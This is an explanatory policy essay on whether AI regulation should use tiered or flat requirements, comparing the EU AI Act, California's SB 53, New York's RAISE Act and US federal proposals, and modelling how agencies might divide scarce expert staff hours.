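# Tiered and flat AI regulation: can agencies focus limited staff on frontier risks?

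## Tiered and flat requirements, and the staff who apply them

The legal duties of firms that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) can be flat or tiered. A flat requirement applies equally to every developer or system in scope, whatever its risk. A tiered requirement uses measurable thresholds, such as a certain annual revenue, to sort developers or systems into tiers, and the duties grow heavier with each tier up to the top one.

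In AI law, the top tier usually consists of the firms that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have mostly used training compute instead. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). People disagree about how well it tracks danger.

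The choice between tiered and flat rules matters to agencies because they have few technical staff. Supporters of tiers object most to flat disclosure duties, which legally require every developer to publish information or file it with an agency. They think these duties waste scarce staff time on low-risk systems, and that tiers would free staff to work on the most dangerous ones. Supporters of flat rules want the same basic duties to apply to every developer. A third group would also keep the duty uniform but let the agency choose which developers to examine, a practice called selective enforcement.

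### What a tier can vary

Regulation can be heavier or lighter in several ways, though people on all sides tend to talk as if there were only one. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to file a yearly safety report. Legislators could require two pages from small developers and two hundred from large ones. They could also keep the same report for everyone, but tell the agency to review only the large developers' reports and archive the rest. Or they could have the agency treat all the reports alike, but inspect large developers every quarter and small ones only after a complaint.

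What the developer must do, what the agency must do with the result, and how often the agency inspects are separate choices. The length of a required report mostly affects the developer's costs, while agency hours depend much more on reviews and inspections. A flat filing duty may therefore require little from an agency beyond a working website, if nobody has to read the filings. A tiered duty can take many staff hours if the law requires a full review of every filing in every tier.

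Supervision means that agency staff examine a firm on a continuing basis. It is separate from receiving the firm's filings, and a law can provide for either without the other. How much of each an agency can manage depends on its regulatory capacity, which includes its staff and their skills, money, legal powers and access to information.

### Where agency hours go

Regulators have to write detailed rules before any firm files anything, and this takes about as long for five firms as for five hundred. For example, the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum contents for developers' safety frameworks, design a licensing scheme for independent verification organizations (private bodies that would assess developers), and define when a modified model needs new paperwork,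 according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

Some of an agency's work grows with the number of firms it regulates, starting with the filings it receives. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, says the Under Secretary would receive safety frameworks, transparency reports, disclosure statements, audit reports and verification assessments, along with the unredacted originals of any public versions that developers had redacted. Handling these filings requires a secure portal, someone to run it, and reviewers who can tell whether a risk assessment is any good. Agencies find such reviewers hard to hire.

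Thresholds create extra work because someone must check which developers have crossed them and whether they are still set at the right level. California gave the second task to its Department of Technology, which must send the legislature recommendations on the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the state's frontier AI bill. A flat requirement avoids most of this work, although an agency still has to decide what counts as an AI system.

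Legislators do not control how often complaints come in. The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces much of the EU AI Act, runs a complaint tool for the public, a secure tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for firms that build on other companies' models, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026).

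Testing models and bringing cases probably take the most hours per firm. The AI Office can demand access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue", in which its staff assess how a provider is meeting its duties and clear up questions. This is close to supervision, and it uses the same technical staff as a formal investigation would. In New York, by contrast, the Attorney General will bring the main cases under the state's frontier AI law, so much of the litigation will fall to the Attorney General's staff rather than to the office that reads the reports.

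### The EU AI Act

Much of the EU AI Act is tiered, and commentators often describe it that way, but it also contains flat requirements. Its rules for general-purpose AI models include both kinds. These models can perform many different tasks, and other firms build them into their own products.

Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content. These duties are flat, or nearly so. A start-up with one modest model must publish the same kind of training summary as OpenAI, though the Act exempts free and open-source models from the documentation duties unless they reach the higher tier. By default, the AI Office has little to do with the results. Providers release the summary to the public and keep the documentation in their own files until a regulator requests it or a firm building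 on the model needs it.

The higher tier begins at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The Act presumes that a model above that threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning the potential for large-scale harm. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's list of these risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

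A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold has to notify the Commission, which leaves the Office with less work to do in finding these models. But the threshold creates only a presumption. A provider may argue that its model does not belong in the tier, and the Commission may add a model that falls below the threshold. Both routes require a technical judgement from the staff whose time the threshold might otherwise save.

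Other duties depend on how a system is used, regardless of the model's size. The provider of any chatbot, from a dentist's booking bot to ChatGPT, must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who deploys a system to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, and those who use emotion-recognition systems must inform the people exposed to them.

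Those transparency duties cover far more systems than one office could watch, so the Act divides enforcement. The AI Office handles systems that come from the same provider as the underlying general-purpose model, and those inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle the rest, except for systems used by EU institutions, which fall to the European Data Protection Supervisor. The duty is therefore flat, but most small businesses' chatbots, such as a dentist's, never reach the office that watches frontier models. That work moves to the member states, and the Commission warns that enforcement will depend on whether they designate and adequately resource their authorities.

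The Act's duties take effect in stages, which also affects the staff's workload. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026, and providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's best-known tier, for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, does not apply yet. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed its main rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers.

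### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, sets duties for two levels of developer and none for developers below them. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue threshold is an entity-based trigger, which means it depends on the developer as a whole and not on one model.

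Developers that meet only the compute test must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report, most of which would fit on one page, gives the firm's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

Large frontier developers must do much more. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. In each transparency report, these developers must also summarize their risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the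 state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models.

One important duty is flat across both levels. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes injury, within 15 days of discovering it. If someone's life is in imminent danger, the developer must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law encourages, but does not require, makers of smaller models to report incidents too.

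SB 53 also shows that a firm's duties can differ greatly from the agency's. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists duties to provide a confidential channel for the quarterly summaries of internal risk and to restrict access to them, but no duty to review them. Developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites. A developer could therefore move from the lower level to the upper one and take on a lot of extra paperwork while adding rather little to the work the office must do.

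Reducing the burden on firms was evidently a large part of the argument for the two levels, which were not created mainly to save staff time. The committee presents them as part of a package of changes "to address opposition concerns". During the bill's passage, legislators raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million, removed models below the compute threshold, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and gave developers under the revenue line a lighter transparency report.

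New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now uses the same two thresholds after amendments that the governor signed in March 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) summarizes the main differences from California. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years. The new office can write its own rules, so it partly controls its own workload. Those rules can include additional reporting requirements, as the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

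### The federal proposals

The United States has no federal law of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals, all of which target frontier AI and rely on a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

The FRONTIER Act has the most elaborate tiers. One of its original sponsors, Representative Jay Obernolte, said that it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", in the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. The July text had these three levels, each of which carried all the duties of the levels below it:

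| Tier | Who falls into it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Also has gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Published safety framework, yearly independent audit, registration |
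| Very large frontier developer | Also has gross revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

The middle tier combines a low revenue threshold with a high spending threshold, so it would catch a laboratory that spends billions on development but has sales of only, say, $100 million a year. Under SB 53, the same laboratory would stay on the lower level. The Under Secretary would license and oversee the verification organizations, which would assess the largest developers on an ongoing basis.

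Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff's 3 December announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". Under this bill too, independent verification organizations would do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would cover "frontier labs". The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) uses that term without giving a compute or revenue figure. Hashim and colleagues explain that the Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, internal or external. This is its biggest difference from the other two proposals, and it probably means the Act would need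 the most government technical staff of the three.

### Current staff and budgets

The EU AI Office has the most complete public staffing figures. In a parliamentary reply from before August 2026, Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

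The total overstates the number of people available for enforcement, because the Office also promotes AI research and adoption. Just before the Office's new powers began on 2 August 2026, its unit for regulation and compliance and its unit for the risks of the most advanced models together employed 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). If over 40 worked on safety, about 30 were left for regulation and compliance. The Commission expected roughly 40 more posts in the two units during 2027. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the Office and the national authorities.

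The American counterpart is much smaller. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and assesses the safety of new AI models. It receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. The report calls the centre "tiny" but gives no headcount. The centre had lost staff, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

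The same report puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for the UK AI Security Institute. Neither body is a regulator in the way the AI Office is. The British institute tests models and does research but has no statute to enforce, so its budget is better evidence of the cost of serious testing than of the cost of processing filings from a whole industry.

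An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act in Congress would have authorized $100 million a year for the American centre from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present funding, and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The July bill moved most of the work to the new Under Secretary but authorized no funds. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill also contained no special hiring authority and only a very limited power to charge fees, and predicts "an unprepared, underpowered office".

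There appear to be no public staffing figures for the states. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) already takes in reports through a secure portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the portal but doesn't mention staff or a budget. The office mainly responds to disasters, and its cybersecurity centre handles the portal, so the people who read AI incident reports may well have other duties too.

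New York's office has no published headcount either, and its duties begin only in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that large frontier developers must each pay a pro rata share of the office's operating expenses, while smaller frontier developers pay nothing. New York's threshold therefore determines both who owes the heavier duties and who pays for the staff.

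## The case for tiers

The argument that tiers would make better use of scarce staff has three premises. First, an agency cannot quickly hire more people who can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous. Second, most of the very large-scale harm that AI might do would come from a handful of developers. Third, flat duties take up many expert hours on systems that could never do such harm. If all three are true, each expert hour would avert more harm under tiers.

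This argument is about the agency's costs. Many of its supporters also want to spare small firms paperwork, and they often don't distinguish between the two aims.

### Expert hours are hard to add

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that even if "money were no object", legislators and regulators would lack the time, attention and technical competence that frontier AI demands. They therefore consider it "a chief priority" to avoid diluting these resources.

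Hiring in Europe supports this view, at least in the short run. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the EU AI Act, describes how slow recruitment, internal paperwork and pressure to balance member states have left positions at the AI Office unfilled, including leadership posts. The office offers base pay of $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical roles. The UK AI Security Institute offers $126,000 to $175,000, and METR, a private organization that evaluates AI models, offers $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles. Senior experts in the European offices of leading AI companies can earn $241,000 to $422,000, excluding shares.

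METR employs 30 people, who work almost entirely on the risks of AI agents. The EU AI Office's safety unit had a little over 40 people at the last count and has to cover every systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted the unit to have 100 people.

Judging by the same figures, money seems to matter more than Ball and Ramakrishnan allow. The British institute is also a public body, and its lowest salary for a senior technical role is higher than the AI Office's highest. A government that raised its pay could presumably add experts within a few years. But the argument for tiers requires only that an agency has limited staff hours to divide among developers this year. In the United States, the supply of experts may even be shrinking. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), an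 October commentary from Federal News Network, calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise now.

Public bodies that test AI models already have to choose which ones to test. In February 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, had about two dozen researchers and said it could not evaluate every released model. It chose models by their estimated risk, using training compute and expected accessibility as rough guides. This supports the claim that expert time is scarce, but it also shows that a public body can concentrate on the riskiest models without a statute that sorts developers into tiers.

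### A few developers could do most of the harm

Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, where systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international governance could likewise focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, recounts that the Labour Party promised binding rules for a similar "handful of companies".

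The case for tiers also requires a reason to think that the few firms at the frontier pose most of the danger. Heim and Koessler (2024) give one in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Models trained with more compute usually make fewer errors on test data, and models that make fewer errors are usually more capable. A more capable model is more useful to malicious users. People also rely on it more widely and for more important tasks, so its failures do more harm.

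None of these links is perfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. Supporters of tiers can tolerate some error because they need the top tier to contain only most of the danger. How much error they can tolerate depends on how bad a missed system would be. Belfield admits that the case for indexing regulation to compute would be much weaker if extra compute stopped improving performance, or if better algorithms made large training runs less necessary.

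The claim also depends on which harms one counts. Biased hiring software can do damage in thousands of small deployments, none of them near the frontier. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado proposes separate laws for these harms. Frontier statutes would stay limited to catastrophic risks. Other laws would deal with discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data, and would apply to the people who use a system, whoever built it.

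The argument for tiers is much easier to defend when separate laws cover different risks. A few developers plausibly account for most of the risk covered by a statute on mass casualties. But someone still has to enforce the other laws, and if the same experts do it, separating the laws saves them no time.

Heim and Koessler similarly would use tiers to handle large-scale risks while keeping some flat duties. They say that most AI requirements should not depend on training compute. For example, they would counter bias through rules on how people apply AI, and would place copyright and privacy duties on every general-purpose model.

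### The hours that flat duties take

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that broad regulation could "divert regulators' attention and resources" from the most concerning risks. They were writing about compute thresholds that cover more and more developers as they go out of date. A flat duty covers the most developers, so the warning should apply to it even more strongly, provided that the agency has to do something about the developers it covers.

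Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of overly broad regulation is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that lawmakers considered until that March. It would have made companies write risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect people's access to jobs or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that an employer who merely advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Writing them would have taken the employer's time, but they would have taken state officials' time only if officials had to read them.

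Reviewing mandatory reports can be expensive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a state working group, cites an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency would spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents. It also warns that when reporting criteria are too broad, agencies risk "drowning signal in noise". Yet it concludes that the benefits of cyber incident reporting probably far exceed the cost, and that standard forms and automated processing can reduce the work. It recommends starting with a narrow set of incidents and widening it as the agency learns.

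Tiers would not stop developers in the top tier from sending useless filings. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for its limited scope but warns that its quarterly summaries of internal risk, which are due even when nothing has changed, could become "bureaucratic sludge" that buries what matters. Only the biggest developers file these summaries, so the problem is how often the law requires them and what they contain.

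### Where supporters would draw the line

Similar thresholds are common outside AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of American banks with at least $250 billion in assets, which the Federal Reserve examines more closely than smaller ones. Thresholds "narrow regulatory attention to a smaller set of entities", according to the report.

Heim and Koessler would use training compute as an "initial filter". A developer can estimate a model's compute before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure. The filter would exclude the many models that are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm, saving the regulator enforcement costs. Only models above the threshold would go through capability tests and risk assessments, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer had to adopt.

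Ball and Ramakrishnan object that measuring compute would itself take up experts' time. Someone has to decide whether the total includes compute used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a failed training run. Developers would have a reason to choose the answer that kept them below the threshold, so regulators would have to audit them. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to spread government resources thinner without making anyone safer.

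They prefer an entity-based trigger, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general AI. Firms' budgets change more slowly than models do, and legislators without technical training can understand them. A firm could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but they think regulators would easily notice because there are so few firms at the frontier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is more sceptical of thresholds based on the developer, because important AI laboratories can have few employees while large firms in other industries do only a little AI work. A trigger that counts only AI spending avoids much of this objection, but it would still miss a developer that built something dangerous cheaply.

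*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), combines compute and spending thresholds. It covers developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government staff would test these developers' models. A standing team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine their safety practices.

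ARI doubts that the government could keep up indefinitely, even with this small group. It expects the number of developers, models and risks to grow, and predicts that the constraint will be "one of volume, not competence". Private verification organizations might then take over part of the work under government supervision. Ball and Ramakrishnan put more weight on competence. If they are right, outside verifiers would help less, because the government would still need experts to judge the verifiers' work.

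Maldonado wants Congress to direct CAISSI, the federal centre that assesses new models, to write and update a definition of frontier models based on capabilities. Such a definition might well identify the right models more accurately than a fixed compute figure. Maintaining it would also give the small centre a continuing technical task.

### The economics of tiers

Brock and Evans (1985) made a more general economic version of the argument in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*. They modelled a regulator that taxes firms to reduce the harm they do to others, where collecting the tax is costly for both the firm and the agency. They showed that when compliance costs large firms less for their size than small ones, tiered rules may be "Pareto-superior" to uniform rules under certain circumstances, meaning that some people are better off and nobody is worse off.

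The basic reason for tiers is that a rule can be worth its cost at a large firm but not at a small one. Suppose that applying a rule to any firm costs the firm and the agency a combined $10,000. The rule averts $1 million of harm at a large firm and $2,000 at a small one. Each time the agency applies the rule to a small firm, society loses $8,000.

Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, notes that Brock and Evans assume the government can observe what type of firm it is dealing with. A real agency often cannot, and in Kaplow's own model the government sees how much a firm produces but not how efficient it is. Each unit of output does some harm, which regulation reduces but does not eliminate. Firms that produce no more than a set amount are exempt, while regulated firms pay a fixed compliance cost plus an extra cost per unit.

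In the most interesting case, the most efficient firms produce well above the exemption limit and accept regulation. Some less efficient firms cut their output to exactly the limit, and the least efficient stay below it anyway. Suppose a regulated firm makes 120 units, each doing $1 of harm, for a total of $120. It then cuts output to 100 units to escape regulation. If each unregulated unit does $1.50 of harm, the total rises to $150. If each does $1.10, the total falls to $110. Raising the exemption can therefore increase or reduce harm, depending on how much output falls and how much more harm each unregulated unit does.

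Kaplow finds that the best exemption may be none, however expensive compliance is, and that higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a higher exemption. These results weaken the common claim that heavy paperwork is in itself a reason to exempt small firms. Kaplow also cites studies of firms that responded to exemptions, including some that stayed small to avoid stricter securities reporting. An AI developer could similarly stop a training run just short of 10^26 operations to avoid a required assessment, though its model might be slightly less capable than planned.

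However, Kaplow's model leaves out the main concern of those who want to save staff time, because it assumes that the government either bears no administrative costs or recovers them all through fees. If fees could pay for more expert hours, flat rules might even help the frontier team. For example, 5,000 small developers paying $1,000 each would raise $5 million a year, half of CAISSI's present budget. Supporters of tiers can reply that the agency would have the money but still couldn't find the people. The strength of this reply depends on pay and hiring rules, which differ a great deal between agencies.

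### Dividing a fixed number of hours

The resource argument is at bottom a problem of allocation. Suppose that an agency has H expert hours a year and n developers to watch. Let hᵢ be the hours it spends on developer i, and Lᵢ(hᵢ) the harm it still expects from that developer afterwards. The agency wants to

minimise L₁(h₁) + L₂(h₂) + … + Lₙ(hₙ), subject to h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ = H.

More hours of examination reduce the expected harm, but with diminishing returns. An examiner might discover on the first day at a laboratory that nobody there tests for biological risks, but will probably find a smaller problem on the two-hundredth.

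At the best division of hours, the last hour spent on each developer averts the same amount of harm. If the last hour at one developer averted more harm than the last hour at another, the agency could reduce total harm by moving an hour to the first. In symbols, −Lᵢ′(hᵢ) = λ for every developer that receives any time, where λ is the harm that one more hour would avert. A developer should receive no time if even the first hour there would avert less than λ.

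For example, suppose that a developer would do expected harm D if nobody examined it, and that h hours of examination reduce this to D/(1 + h/1,000). The first 1,000 hours halve the harm, and halving it again takes another 2,000. Suppose also that D is nine times as large for developer A as for developer B. An agency with only 2,000 hours should spend them all on A, because each of those hours averts more harm than the first hour on B would. With 6,000 hours, it should spend 5,000 on A and 1,000 on B.

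The argument for concentrating on frontier laboratories is therefore strongest for agencies with the fewest staff. As an agency grows, each extra hour spent on those laboratories achieves less, and at some point the agency does better to spend time elsewhere. It could do so without examining every small developer. A few hours spent on complaints or a random sample could avert more harm than the six-thousandth hour at a laboratory that examiners already know well.

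An hour of staff time averts harm only if it changes what a firm does, so the calculation depends on more than potential harm. Garvie and Keeler, writing in the *Journal of Public Economics*, modelled a pollution regulator with limited enforcement resources. They found that the regulator should usually devote a larger share of those resources to firms for which cutting pollution is more expensive. By analogy, an AI agency might spend less time on a dangerous but cooperative laboratory than on a somewhat less dangerous one that resists safeguards.

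A law that requires the agency to review every filing makes it spend some hours on every developer, including those that should receive none. Exempting low-risk developers removes this minimum. But if the exemption also stops the agency from examining them when it has good reason to, it fixes their hours at zero, which can be just as wasteful.

### An invented example

An imaginary agency has 40 technical staff who each work 1,600 hours a year, for a total of 64,000 hours. It oversees 10 frontier developers and 5,000 low-risk ones. For simplicity, the agency divides any time it doesn't spend on the low-risk developers equally among the frontier developers.

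Under a flat duty with full review, staff spend 8 hours on each of the 5,000 low-risk filings, or 40,000 hours in all. That leaves 2,400 hours for each frontier developer. Under tiers, the low-risk filers are exempt, but the agency spends 4,000 hours on disputes about who belongs in the top tier, which leaves 6,000 hours for each frontier developer. The agency could also keep the flat duty and only store the filings, which would take half an hour each.

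| Rule | Hours used before frontier work begins | Hours left per frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Flat duty, every filing reviewed | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| Tiers, low-risk developers exempt | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Flat duty, filings stored | 2,500 | 6,150 |

Tiers allow two and a half times as many hours for each frontier developer as full review does. If the formula from the previous example holds for these developers, the share of their potential harm that remains falls from about 29% to 14%. This is a large gain, but diminishing returns make it smaller than the extra hours might suggest.

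If the agency would otherwise just store low-risk filings, tiers leave it with 150 fewer staff hours for each frontier developer. The two rules take equal staff time when staff spend 48 minutes on each low-risk filing, and the flat duty takes less if they spend under 48 minutes. If the disputes took 10,000 hours instead of 4,000, the break-even point would rise to two hours per filing.

The argument for tiers is therefore strong if a flat duty requires an expert to review every filing, but weak if the agency can store the filings in a database and open them only when it has a reason to.

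The example also shows that an agency can concentrate too much on the frontier. Suppose the agency adopts tiers, then moves 1,000 of the hours it spends on each frontier developer, 10,000 in total, to spot checks on the other 5,000 developers. The remaining harm from frontier developers rises from about 14% to 17% of its potential. If the other 5,000 together have a tenth of the frontier's potential harm, and the checks halve it, the checks prevent about twice as much harm as the shift adds at the frontier.

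### Remaining assumptions

In a real agency, not every employee can do every job, but the example assumes that whoever checks a dentist's chatbot filing could otherwise test a frontier model for biological risks. If junior staff or software handle the simple filings, exempting small developers saves the agency money but few expert hours.

The saved hours must also go to the frontier team. Managers could use them for something else, or legislators could see a shorter list of regulated firms and cut the budget. Even with more hours, experts can't do much testing without access to models and computers. *Regulating AI Agents* finds no clear guidance in the AI Act on how the AI Office should obtain the computing power that serious evaluations need.

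The example fixes the number of frontier developers at ten. With twenty, tiers would leave 3,000 hours for each, and ARI already expects the covered group to grow. The case for tiers also depends on the threshold covering the right developers, and on those left out not becoming much more dangerous because nobody is watching. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous capabilities might one day spread to many developers behind the frontier, and say they have no "very good answer" to how the law should deal with those developers' systems.

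## The case for flat requirements

Dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier, and an agency will know little about those developers if the law excuses them from reporting. Supporters of flat requirements therefore argue that an agency needs reports from every developer to find out where the danger is. They also argue that ordinary systems already do serious harm. They expect a single rule to spare the agency disputes about who is covered, and to be harder for industry to lobby away.

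Most people who make these arguments would still set some threshold rather than impose identical duties on every developer, so their work is better evidence against particular thresholds than for a flat rule.

### Learning where the danger is

American states register cars, and federal agencies register medical devices and pesticides. Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) argues that registers like these make an industry "legible" to the state. Officials can then see who is doing what, which they need to know to write or enforce sensible rules. The United States has no such register for AI, although China has registers for algorithms and chatbots.

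In 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of large AI models. Developers would report each model's training compute, number of parameters, training data, test results and known risks. They would not have to meet any standard or run any particular test, and the government would keep the information confidential. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, so buyers would do some of the checking that agency staff would otherwise do.

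This proposal partly answers the resource argument for tiers. Hadfield wants the registry's staff to gain expertise from the disclosures, and hopes the registry will become the "seed crystal" for any later regulator. Reading filings would then take staff time but also build regulatory capacity.

But the proposal covers only frontier models. Its original threshold was just above GPT-4, the largest model available in 2023. The three authors chose it because the state lacked knowledge of models beyond that point, not because they thought the risk began there. Hadfield considers older, single-purpose AI "highly legible" because it is usually part of a product from an identifiable business. On this reasoning, a dentist's booking bot would not need to register. Extending the argument to all developers requires showing that the state also lacks knowledge of ordinary systems. That may be true of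 a hiring tool that an employer builds in a week on top of another company's model.

Some evidence suggests that firms don't keep track of their own systems. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from a public database of AI failures. The organization's own monitoring caught only 24, and journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the rest. In 77.1% of the incidents, the authors found no evidence of the continuing monitoring that the EU AI Act prescribes for high-risk systems.

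Those figures probably exaggerate the problem. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that a public database will miss most failures that firms catch and fix quietly. The EU's monitoring rules for high-risk systems also don't apply yet. Mumtaz and colleagues report that 87.5% of internally detected incidents met the monitoring standard at least partly, compared with 5.3% of other incidents. That comparison is partly circular, because they used how an incident was detected to judge whether the firm was monitoring.

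Even if taken at face value, the study gives only mixed support to universal reporting. A duty to report might push firms to look for failures, but a firm that never looks has nothing to report. Journalists and users found most of the incidents in the study, and a complaints line would let them report what they find.

A filing's value depends on whether it separates dangerous developers from harmless ones. Suppose that 5 of the imaginary agency's 5,000 low-risk developers are building something dangerous. If staff visit 104 developers at random, they have about a one in ten chance of finding any of the five. Now suppose that everyone files a short form, and that four of the five dangerous developers and 2% of the harmless ones give suspicious answers. Staff can then visit the roughly 104 developers with suspicious answers and find four of the dangerous ones. This gain disappears if the dangerous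 developers' forms look like everyone else's, either because those developers lie or because they have never tested for the danger.

Supporters of tiers reply that agencies learn the most from frontier developers' reports. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) on how to implement SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. California gathers that evidence only from frontier developers, which works well for risks that appear first in the largest models but does little for risks that depend on how people use a small one.

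### Harm from ordinary systems

Frazier and Reddie (2025) argue in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* that bias, false information and misuse often come from models far below the frontier, and that a small system in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a huge one used only in a laboratory. They draw an analogy with vehicles. A large pickup truck is heavier and more powerful than a small Fiat, but a careful driver taking the truck through a city at 10 mph endangers fewer people than an inexperienced teenager driving the Fiat at 90, and both have to obey the same speed limit.

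Supporters of flat requirements also point out that a model learns statistical patterns from its training data and becomes less reliable on cases unlike that data. A model that learned medicine mainly from English-language texts from North American hospitals could make serious errors with records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa, and a regulator could not predict this from the model's training compute.

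The label "low-risk" is open to dispute. The California Assembly's privacy committee warns in an analysis that automated decision systems in employment, healthcare and criminal justice can "automate discrimination and erroneous denials of opportunities and rights". The committee contrasts these systems with frontier models, which can do a much broader range of tasks. But a narrower system can still do serious harm, for example if an error keeps someone in jail.

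Members of the public seem to share this concern. In 2026 California invited all residents to join an online consultation on AI. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), two of the three themes with the most support were setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely, and holding AI companies accountable for the harm they cause. One participant suggested testing models for bias before release. The participants chose to take part, so their views may not match those of Californians in general.

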